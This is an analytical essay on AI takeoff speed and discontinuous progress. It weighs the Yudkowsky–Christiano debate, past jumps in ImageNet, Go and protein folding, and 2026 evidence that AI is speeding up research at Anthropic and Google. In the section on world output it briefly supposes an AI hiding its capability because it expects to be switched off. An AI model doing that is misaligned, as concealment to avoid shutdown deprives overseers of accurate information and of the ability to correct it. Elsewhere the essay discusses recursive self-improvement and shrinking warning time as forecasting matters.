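Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on those numbers. He points out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it consisted almost entirely of things other AI systems already had, such as the same basic mathematics and the same kind of chips. A program with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may be much less than 95% as good as a program with all 20. Similarly, he says the first AlphaFold foreshadowed the second, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

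Christiano replied that Go programs improved suddenly because a large laboratory entered a field of individual programmers, and that the jump was still only "a few years". DeepMind's published ratings support that figure for the first AlphaGo, but he himself estimated about ten years for AlphaGo Zero.

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008 about the future of AI, accepts that AlphaGo Zero was a big gain but argues that it shouldn't change many minds. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares it to a big earthquake, which shouldn't much alter anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size.

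He is right about people whose estimates already allowed for such gains. If one in 50 notable advances is a very large gain, then 50 advances have a 64% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 5%. Seeing at least one such gain in 50 advances should barely change the view of someone who already believed the rate was one in 50, but it favours that rate over one in 1,000 by 13 to 1. Yudkowsky is arguing against people who hadn't expected gains like AlphaGo Zero's at all.

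The claim about past discontinuities therefore holds in a weaker form. Each change of method produced up to several years of progress in a single step, and within four to six years each field was 10 to 27 years ahead of its old trend.

### Will AI need another method?

If language models keep improving until they are general, there will be no crossover to a new method and so no jump of this kind. This looks more likely in late 2026 than it did in 2021. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index is above the trend line for reasoning models, and models have helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

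Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that language models will fall short, and asks how long the wait for a successor might be. Its author, Scott Alexander, uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $t$ years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another $s$ years is

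$$P(\text{wait} > s) = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so $t=9$. That gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance that important within about five years. If general AI needs only a change as big as reasoning models, which are two years old, the same formula gives a 25% chance within eight months.

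These estimates each rely on a single waiting time, so they are very rough. They do show that "AI needs a new method" and "general AI is far away" are separate claims.

Alexander also thinks a new method would probably start at the level where language models stop improving, and then improve at the same rate they did. He argues that companies have little reason to switch while more compute still improves results, and that they will try existing alternatives once it stops doing so. If he is right, AI could need a new method and still advance without a jump. His claim about the rate doesn't fit the record very well. On ImageNet, the error rate halved far faster after the change of method than before it, and reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as the models they overtook.

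### Byrnes's brain-like AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes the best case for an abrupt successor to language models. He doesn't expect language models to carry out large projects unaided, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue, however much companies improve them. He doesn't argue for this, and says we will find out fairly soon.

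Byrnes argues that a better kind of learning algorithm must exist, because people have one in their heads. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning procedure. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design they had on the savannah. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without working out how it learns.

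Byrnes expects the algorithm to take little compute to run once somebody finds it. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022.

He also expects the last stretch to be very short. Once such a system first does something impressive, he estimates that reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most two years. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. Byrnes wouldn't rule out a single training run covering all of it.

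His reason is that language models learn by imitating human writing. That gives them useful skills early, but it becomes unclear how to improve them once they have absorbed what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did in board games. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, it would have solved nearly every problem that could have stopped it, so it would need little more to go far beyond human ability.

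In the earlier model of an old and a new method, Byrnes expects the new method's line to be almost vertical where it crosses the old one. Few people would notice the lower part of the line, where the new method did badly what language models already did well. The better language models become, the longer the new method would go unnoticed.

One objection is that somebody would already have found anything so valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also notes that mathematicians had not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that it might have a short, elegant proof nobody had thought of.

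Williams reports that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so that example is out of date. The larger problem for Byrnes is that he expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to software libraries or search engines. If they can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, they might also help find his algorithm. He replies that it wouldn't matter much who found it, since the danger begins afterwards. But models capable of such a discovery would probably already have changed AI research a great deal, so the world would have more warning than he expects.

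A more serious objection is that early brain-like systems would probably be crude. They might need a thousand times the compute of later ones, but companies with data centres built for language models could run them anyway. Companies could also combine them with language models and get some benefit early. Evolution built the brain in small steps, most of which had to be useful by themselves, so an incomplete copy should have some use.

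Byrnes can't think of a flaw that would let such a system do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. If researchers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Language models are one counterexample, since their basic recipe is fairly simple and people have still spent years improving it. In July 2026 Byrnes added that those improvements came largely from the models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

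The experiments on the board game Hex test part of Byrnes's analogy with AlphaZero. The networks' strength was flat at first, as he would expect, then rose steadily with compute. Nothing in those curves suggests that the climb past human level would be unusually short.

Byrnes's argument is coherent, and it supplies a mechanism for a sudden rise, which ImageNet doesn't. It depends on the brain's existence and on a guess about how much work remains once somebody understands the brain, and hardly at all on past jumps in AI. Someone who finds it convincing would still find it convincing if AlexNet had been exactly on trend.

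### From one task to many

Hanson mainly objects to using Go as evidence because Go is narrow. As Issawiki explains his view, a Go program is one small technology, whereas general ability is more like a city or a country, which has to do many things well. On this view, it doesn't matter whether Go strength jumped, even inside DeepMind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes intelligence as a large collection of tools, none fully general, and says most of the value of tools lies in the specific ones. A leap in one tool would then barely change the collection.

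Smooth progress can also cause narrow jumps. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. A car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a human driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might then leap when such cars become common, although the cars had been improving gradually for years. AI Impacts doubts that such leaps are usually large, because people adopt new technology in pieces. Drivers, for example, have long used computers for navigation.

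The reply to Hanson is that some methods do improve many skills together. Yudkowsky gave the example of GPT-3, which was suddenly better than GPT-2 at many things. Reasoning models are a better example, since their arrival steepened the trend on three of Epoch AI's four measures. But this jump was worth at most two years of progress.

AlphaFold 2 was a bigger advance on its own task, but it predicted the shapes of proteins and did little else. Among the crossovers that researchers have measured, the more dramatic jumps came in narrow systems, and the one general change was mostly a change in the rate of progress. Four cases are too few to establish a rule.

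### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a general jump comes from evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase made the animals somewhat cleverer, while the second eventually led to nuclear weapons and spacecraft.

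Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, and science is of little use for that. The abilities evolution selects for improve smoothly, but others can jump as side effects. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A normal company would never leave such an obvious gain untouched for so long, and neither will AI developers, who want their systems to be useful.

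AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to groups. Language lets people pass on inventions, so humanity's rapid rise may have come more from culture than from individual intelligence. If so, AI may not have the same leap ahead of it, because language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky says it isn't clear to him why "evolution wasn't trying" would answer the observation that our ancestors got better at science so quickly. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If a few genes turned a chimpanzee-like brain into one that could learn nearly anything, then some small design change brings a large gain in generality, and AI developers might come across it too.

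Christiano's essay contains a limit on how much the apes can prove. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that evolution would have produced such a leap simply because it was selecting for something else, even if intelligence itself has no thresholds. Then the leap can raise the odds that intelligence does have thresholds by at most a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{leap}\mid\text{thresholds})}{P(\text{leap}\mid\text{no thresholds})} \le \frac{1}{q}.$$

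If $q$ is one half, the odds can at most double, so someone who started at 20% can reach at most 33%. If $q$ is one in 20, the same person could reach 83%. Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away awkward cases usually deserve a low $q$. Christiano's explanation seems to deserve a higher one, because unselected features of animals and machines often change abruptly. AI Impacts' survey also found abrupt changes in the incidental features of technologies.

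The analogy is even weaker as a guide to timing. Astral Codex Ten scales the 500 million years since animal life diversified to the history of AI since 1955, so that the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans become about one year. It calls the comparison very forced, and the result can change with the starting point. Counting evolution from 100 million years ago would turn one year into nearly five.

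Even Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that the way modern AI learns might follow a smoother path than evolution did. Since then, companies have released a long series of models that are broadly useful but still worse than people at much of what people do. These models are the kind of intermediate stage that seems to be missing between chimpanzees and humans, although extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus* once filled part of that gap.

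### Why worse versions usually come first

Christiano's positive argument begins with how most technology develops. If somebody can build a remarkable machine this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one last year. A slightly worse version of something extremely valuable is still very valuable, so people will build it, sell it and improve it, and each new version will be only a little ahead of the one before. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought that small ideas rarely have large effects without a lot of further work, and that such effects are rarer the more people have already searched the area.

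Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by asking how "lumpy" progress is. Issawiki quotes him as saying that a team that found one unusually big lump might leap far ahead of the others, though he thinks most progress comes from many little things. Issawiki finds "lumpy" unclear, since the word could arguably apply or not apply to a field where most ideas are tiny and a few are enormous. As a rough measure, large jumps supplied about 14% of progress in the trends in AI Impacts' history of technology. The share is probably lower in technologies that weren't chosen for looking abrupt.

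AI Impacts also has a reason to expect smoother progress in value for money than in technical measures. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. Bullet speed might therefore jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since it is unclear whether they improved energy per dollar. The argument is theoretical, though, and assumes that people know where the threshold is.

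Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of a new technology usually exist beforehand but denies that they give useful warning. An almost self-sustaining nuclear pile existed an hour before the first self-sustaining one. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No one released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the growth rate is the same.

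The aeroplane is a poor example for Yudkowsky when judged by measures that travellers cared about, since the Wrights' first machine was about as fast as a good ocean liner and had almost no range. AI Impacts observes that a new invention always makes an infinite jump in something. The width of flying machines, for example, went from zero to about 40 feet. If the jump matters, it should also appear in some broader measure that people were already improving, and first versions seldom do well on such measures.

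Yudkowsky also objects that Christiano's argument works only if investors already know which path leads to general AI and have crowded onto it. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something true and discoverable that few people yet believe. If the right path is a secret, one group could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Companies were spending plenty on software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team with the size and resources of AlphaGo's was building a similar Go program.

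Christiano answers that it is hard to pull far ahead in a field with hundreds of billions of dollars in it, though it could still happen. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from \$100 billion in total to \$1 trillion in a single year. His answer seems right for language models, where several rich companies compete. It applies much less to a method like Byrnes's, which would start in an uncrowded area and need little money.

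Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, perhaps states the disagreement most clearly. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he says the question is whether improvement will come from existing systems moving along their curves or from new systems on much steeper ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that a leap during one system's training matters only if that system ends up far better than the previous one.

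Christiano accepts that a new system can improve faster than its predecessor. He told Yudkowsky that the outcome then depends on whether developers release the new system when it is still slightly worse than the old one or only once it is far ahead, and he was betting on the early release. The earlier formula for delayed entry shows how much the timing matters. If a new method improves 20 times as fast as the old one, it will be $19/12 \approx 1.6$ years ahead of trend if it enters a month after drawing level, and 38 years ahead if it enters two years after.

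Byrnes expects developers to delay release for a long time relative to the method's speed, because cheap training would leave them with no urgent need for revenue and strong reason to keep improving the system. Reasoning models, the only recent general case, came out when they were at most a couple of years ahead of trend. They were also expensive to train and run, and their makers needed customers.

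The two men also disagreed about what would happen before general AI. Christiano predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would steadily improve from nearly useless, a little at a time, and that AI would gradually speed up AI research. Both have happened. He was less accurate about revenue. He guessed that OpenAI's coding model, Codex, would start below \$10 million a year and then double annually, but the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew nearly fivefold in 2025. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

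This counts somewhat in Christiano's favour, because his forecast ruled out more. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expects a break only when AI first becomes deeply general. Christiano complained that such a view lets its holders claim credit for every surprise without risking a prediction. Yudkowsky did risk one in their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, which he won by one bit.

### How much three cases can settle

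Suppose that some fixed share $p$ of AI's method crossovers bring a jump of at least ten years in one step, and that we start with no idea what $p$ is, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If $k$ of the first $n$ crossovers jumped, the chance that the next one will is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

ImageNet, Go and protein folding are three crossovers. If none of them counts as a jump, the next has a $1/5$ chance of being one. If Go counts, perhaps because of Christiano's ten-year estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the chance is $2/5$. A disagreement of a few years over one estimate can therefore double the chance.

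Both figures are very imprecise. With no jumps in three cases, the 95% range for $p$ runs from about 1% to 60%, and with one jump it runs from 7% to 81%. Three crossovers without a jump are only 1.7 times as likely if 5% of crossovers involve a jump as if 20% do. It would take 18 crossovers in a row without a jump to bring the estimate down to 5%.

The starting assumption also matters. Someone who began with Sempere's 10% estimate for ordinary technologies, and gave it as much weight as ten earlier cases, would end up at 8% without Go and 15% with it.

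The choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which we estimate the probability, matters even more. The table applies the same formula to several reference classes.

| Cases counted | Jumps | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Go, proteins: biggest single step | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| The same, with Go as a jump | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| The same, over the whole change of method | 3 of 3 | 80% |
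| ImageNet, Go, proteins, reasoning models: biggest single step | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| AI Impacts' historical trends | 12 of 38 | 33% |
| Sempere's technologies, after a stricter check | 4 of 50 | 10% |
| Yudkowsky's usual examples | 6 of 6 | 88% |
| Christiano's usual examples | 0 of 6 | 13% |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. AI Impacts and Sempere counted technologies that ever had a very large jump, not changes of method. The last two rows use the examples that Astral Codex Ten lists for each man. Yudkowsky's are Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the human brain, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Christiano's are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess programs, computers, ships and the growth of the world economy. Alexander calls trading analogies like this "reference class tennis". Both lists include examples that fit poorly. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 fall short of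 a ten-year jump by the main measures, and ships include the Great Eastern, one of the clearest jumps in AI Impacts' survey.

The third row differs from the first only in counting a whole change of method, over four to six years, instead of its largest step. Both measures are reasonable, but for different purposes. A safety team that needs to know whether next month's model could be far beyond this month's should use the single step. A government that takes five years to pass a law should probably use the whole change. By that measure, all three cases moved more than a decade ahead of trend before such a law would have taken effect.

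All these percentages are for the next change of method, of any kind. The argument also requires that general AI depend on such a change and that the jump carry over to general ability. If each of these two conditions has a 50% chance, and they are independent of each other and of the jump, a 20% chance of a jump becomes 5%, a 40% chance becomes 10% and an 80% chance becomes 20%. Someone who agrees with Byrnes would put all three probabilities near 100%, but little of that confidence would come from the three crossovers.

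## Sudden jumps and fast takeoff are different claims

Even if the next change of method brings no jump, AI could still go from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it within a year or two, which would be a fast takeoff. A jump can also happen without a fast takeoff, though people often associate the two.

### A test based on world output

Takeoff speed is hard to measure in calendar time because people disagree about when AI reaches human level. Yudkowsky's 2008 estimate ranged from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano's definition, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, avoids this problem by measuring world economic output. He predicts a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

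World output now grows just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. The table shows growth in three imaginary economies that had all been growing at 3%.

| Year | Growth rate doubles yearly | Growth rate quadruples yearly | One jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 48% | 3% |
| 4 | 24% | 192% | 3% |
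| 5 | 48% | – | 3% |
| 6 | 96% | – | 3% |
| 7 | 192% | – | 3% |

The economy in the first column more than doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, and first doubles within a single year in year 7. Christiano would call that slow, although output grows about thirteenfold in seven years. The second economy doubles in year 4 after growing only 76% over the previous four years, so its takeoff is fast. Yet its growth rate rises by the same factor every year, without a sudden jump.

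In the third economy, output grows 50% in one year, which puts it nearly 13 years ahead of trend and past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Growth then returns to 3%, and output never doubles within four years, let alone one.

Yudkowsky doubts that economic output is a good gauge of AI capability. Governments may keep driverless cars off the roads for years after the cars work, and an AI that expected people to switch it off might hide its capability. In either case, output would stay flat and then appear to jump, even if capability had grown smoothly. This is a good objection to using Christiano's test as an alarm, though it is weaker against using the test as a definition.

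### Where a fast takeoff could come from

A new method could deliver most of the gain at once, as Steven Byrnes expects of brain-like AI. The history of ImageNet, Go and protein folding is direct evidence about this possibility, but three cases support only a loose estimate.

An overhang, or stock of unused resources, could also cause a fast takeoff by letting a company make several years of progress in months. Go had an overhang of money and talent before AlphaGo, and gw also attributes OpenAI's sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026 to an overhang. But an overhang runs out, so it produces a fast takeoff only if it is big enough to last through the whole takeoff.

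The remaining possibility is that AI speeds up AI research. Past crossovers provide almost no evidence about this, because none of the systems could help build its successor. AlexNet, for example, could classify images but couldn't suggest a better network. The closest historical case is probably computer hardware, where engineers have long used computers to design chips and progress stayed smooth. Yudkowsky replies that the engineers themselves never got faster. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do eighteen months of thinking in under a minute, and he sees no reason why the next generation of chips should then take another eighteen months. Building and testing the chips would still take time, though.

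Whether this kind of feedback leads to a takeoff depends on how strong it is. Suppose the next doubling of AI's capability takes six months, and each later doubling takes a fraction $f$ of the time of the one before. Ten doublings then take

$$6\times\frac{1-f^{10}}{1-f}\ \text{months}.$$

With $f=0.8$ the total is 27 months, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 30 months. With $f$ very close to 1 the total is 60 months. If improvements get harder to find faster than AI's help grows, $f$ is above 1, and $f=1.1$ gives 96 months. The curve is smooth in every case.

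Christiano accepts that AI which can improve AI will lead to runaway growth. But he expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so the speed-up should be gradual. The events of 2026 fit that expectation fairly well.

### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence on feedback comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

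METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On the main public measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

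The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

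Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its broadest conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. One researcher favoured an explanation that appears in the published version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

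### Reasoning training that arrived late

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but suspects that reasoning training, which had doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024, simply reached Anthropic a year later. If AI's help had doubled a pace that reasoning training had already doubled, progress should by now be about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Nor did anyone credit coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when they weren't good enough to help much.

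This reading also explains why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies. OpenAI had already sped up by the time METR's baseline period was under way, so the industry as a whole sped up less afterward.

Nostalgebraist and METR both think that something besides AI helped in late 2025, but they disagree about 2026. Nostalgebraist thinks the steeper line is the normal pace of progress once a company trains heavily with reinforcement learning. METR thinks the original push would have faded by now and that AI's help has replaced it. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown for reinforcement learning, which is one reason to expect such fading. METR's specific reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

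### A jump with Mythos

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's AECI chart with different sets of models and trend lines. The post proposes a level jump in the spring of 2026 with Mythos Preview, the first of a family that dprkay takes to be larger than Anthropic's Opus models, followed by a smaller change of slope. Leaving out the mid-sized Sonnet models, a jump plus a line 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos was available, to give researchers time to learn to use it, the factor is 1.69.

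The main reason to believe there was a jump is that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, which came out later. A purely smooth speed-up doesn't easily explain that, unless Anthropic put unusually little compute into the later model. But a jump alone doesn't explain all the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but the unreleased models on METR's chart rule that out.

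The chart has few points, and the slopes depend heavily on which ones are included. Without the Mythos models, the Opus line climbs by 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for Mythos. If these trends continued, Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so one of the trends must change. dprkay suspects that Opus has been catching up by learning from Mythos outputs, and that the whole pattern might be noise that happens to match people's expectations. Still, dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

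The three readings therefore differ more on what caused the present pace than on the pace itself. A jump from a bigger model doesn't repeat unless the company builds an even bigger one, but a feedback loop, once started, can get stronger without anything new.

### What a doubling would require

If AI's help has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows with training compute and with better algorithms, and AI's help mostly affects the algorithms. If compute grows at rate $g_K$ and algorithms used to improve at rate $g_A$, then making the total grow $s$ times as fast requires algorithms to improve $x$ times as fast, where

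$$x = s + (s-1)\frac{g_K}{g_A}.$$

For $s=2$ and equal rates, $x$ is 3. Better algorithms come from both researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must be $x^2 = 9$ times as effective. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

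Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from internal models at about 12 times, a surprisingly close match that may not mean much. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave the staff survey little weight, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The formula also magnifies any error in the speed-up. Researchers would have to be only about 2.6 times as effective to reach METR's lower figure of 1.3, but 25 times as effective to reach its upper figure of 3.

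Cotra warns in a subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that this extrapolation combines. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson made a large update on the first and a moderate update on the second.

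Davidson argues that progress will keep accelerating only if each link in a loop is strong enough. More capable models must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must raise total research effort without matching growth in compute, and the extra effort must produce more capable models. The first link now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, and the second only slightly stronger. A doubling achieved with labour alone refutes the view that the slowest-growing input always limits progress, but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. Someone who doesn't believe that AI drove the speed-up should instead conclude that research effort is more productive than expected. Even with no further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

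### OpenAI and Google

If AI models can double a company's pace, other companies with similar models should see similar speedups. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) uses OpenAI's published data to argue that they don't. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and lines of code per contributor rose by a factor of about eight on a naive reading, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off.

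That counts against METR's conclusion but doesn't refute it. Chips limit how many experiments anyone can run, but AI could help by choosing better ones, which wouldn't show up in a count of experiments. The same evidence could equally mean that compute is already the bottleneck and most of the tokens contribute very little.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

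In the same week, however, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told a roundtable that AI development at the company was speeding up and that models were now helping to build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, went further and called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

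Part of the conflict is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term for an AI that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and adds that "We are not there yet". At Google the term covers AI that helps people design, train and debug the next model, which could happen without any overall speed-up. In September AI was heavily involved in 91% of the lab's code changes, up from 44% in April, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

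A large gain in one component can produce only a small gain overall. In 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut overall training time by about 1%. That part must originally have taken only about 5% of the training time.

Kavukcuoglu spoke six weeks after the safety report, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models in between, so the situation may have changed. But he was speaking for a company that has to justify spending nearly \$205 billion on infrastructure this year. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that the interview contains no figure for how much the technique helped, and that "recursive self-improvement" was the *Financial Times*'s phrase rather than a direct quotation. The October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes a newer measurement.

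### Warning time

Each view gives a different amount of notice. Imagine an ability that was four years away at a company's pace before October 2025.

| View | Pace | Time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up, as in Google's October report | 1 | 48 months |
| dprkay's slope after the Mythos jump | 1.63 | 29 months |
| A steady doubled pace, as on nostalgebraist's account | 2 | 24 months |
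| Feedback that doubles the pace again every year | 2 and rising | 15 months |

The last row is an illustration, since nobody has measured whether the pace is still rising. None of the rows includes a future jump. A safety team that assumed approximate continuity, as Google DeepMind's does, could be right about continuity in every row and still have less than a third of the time it expected.

In the first three rows, planning by trend lines works if the planner fits a separate line for each company and refits it when the slope changes. A line through the industry's record would have missed Anthropic's change of pace while OpenAI was ahead. In the last row, even a freshly fitted line gives dates that are too late, and the error grows with the distance to the milestone. At the current doubled pace, the ability in the table would be due in 24 months, nine months after it had arrived. Successive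 models that keep landing above the latest line would suggest that the last row applies.

According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff would let developers test systems slightly below human level and give governments a chance to react, although the many competing actors would make the process hard to steer. In a fast takeoff, the safety work would have to be ready in advance, and whoever got there first would have far more control over what happens.

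Companies also learn how much AI is speeding up their research before the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, though the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

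Many specialists were also surprised. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra judged from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The filing came about three months after the August report, which is a fifth of the warning time in the table's last row.
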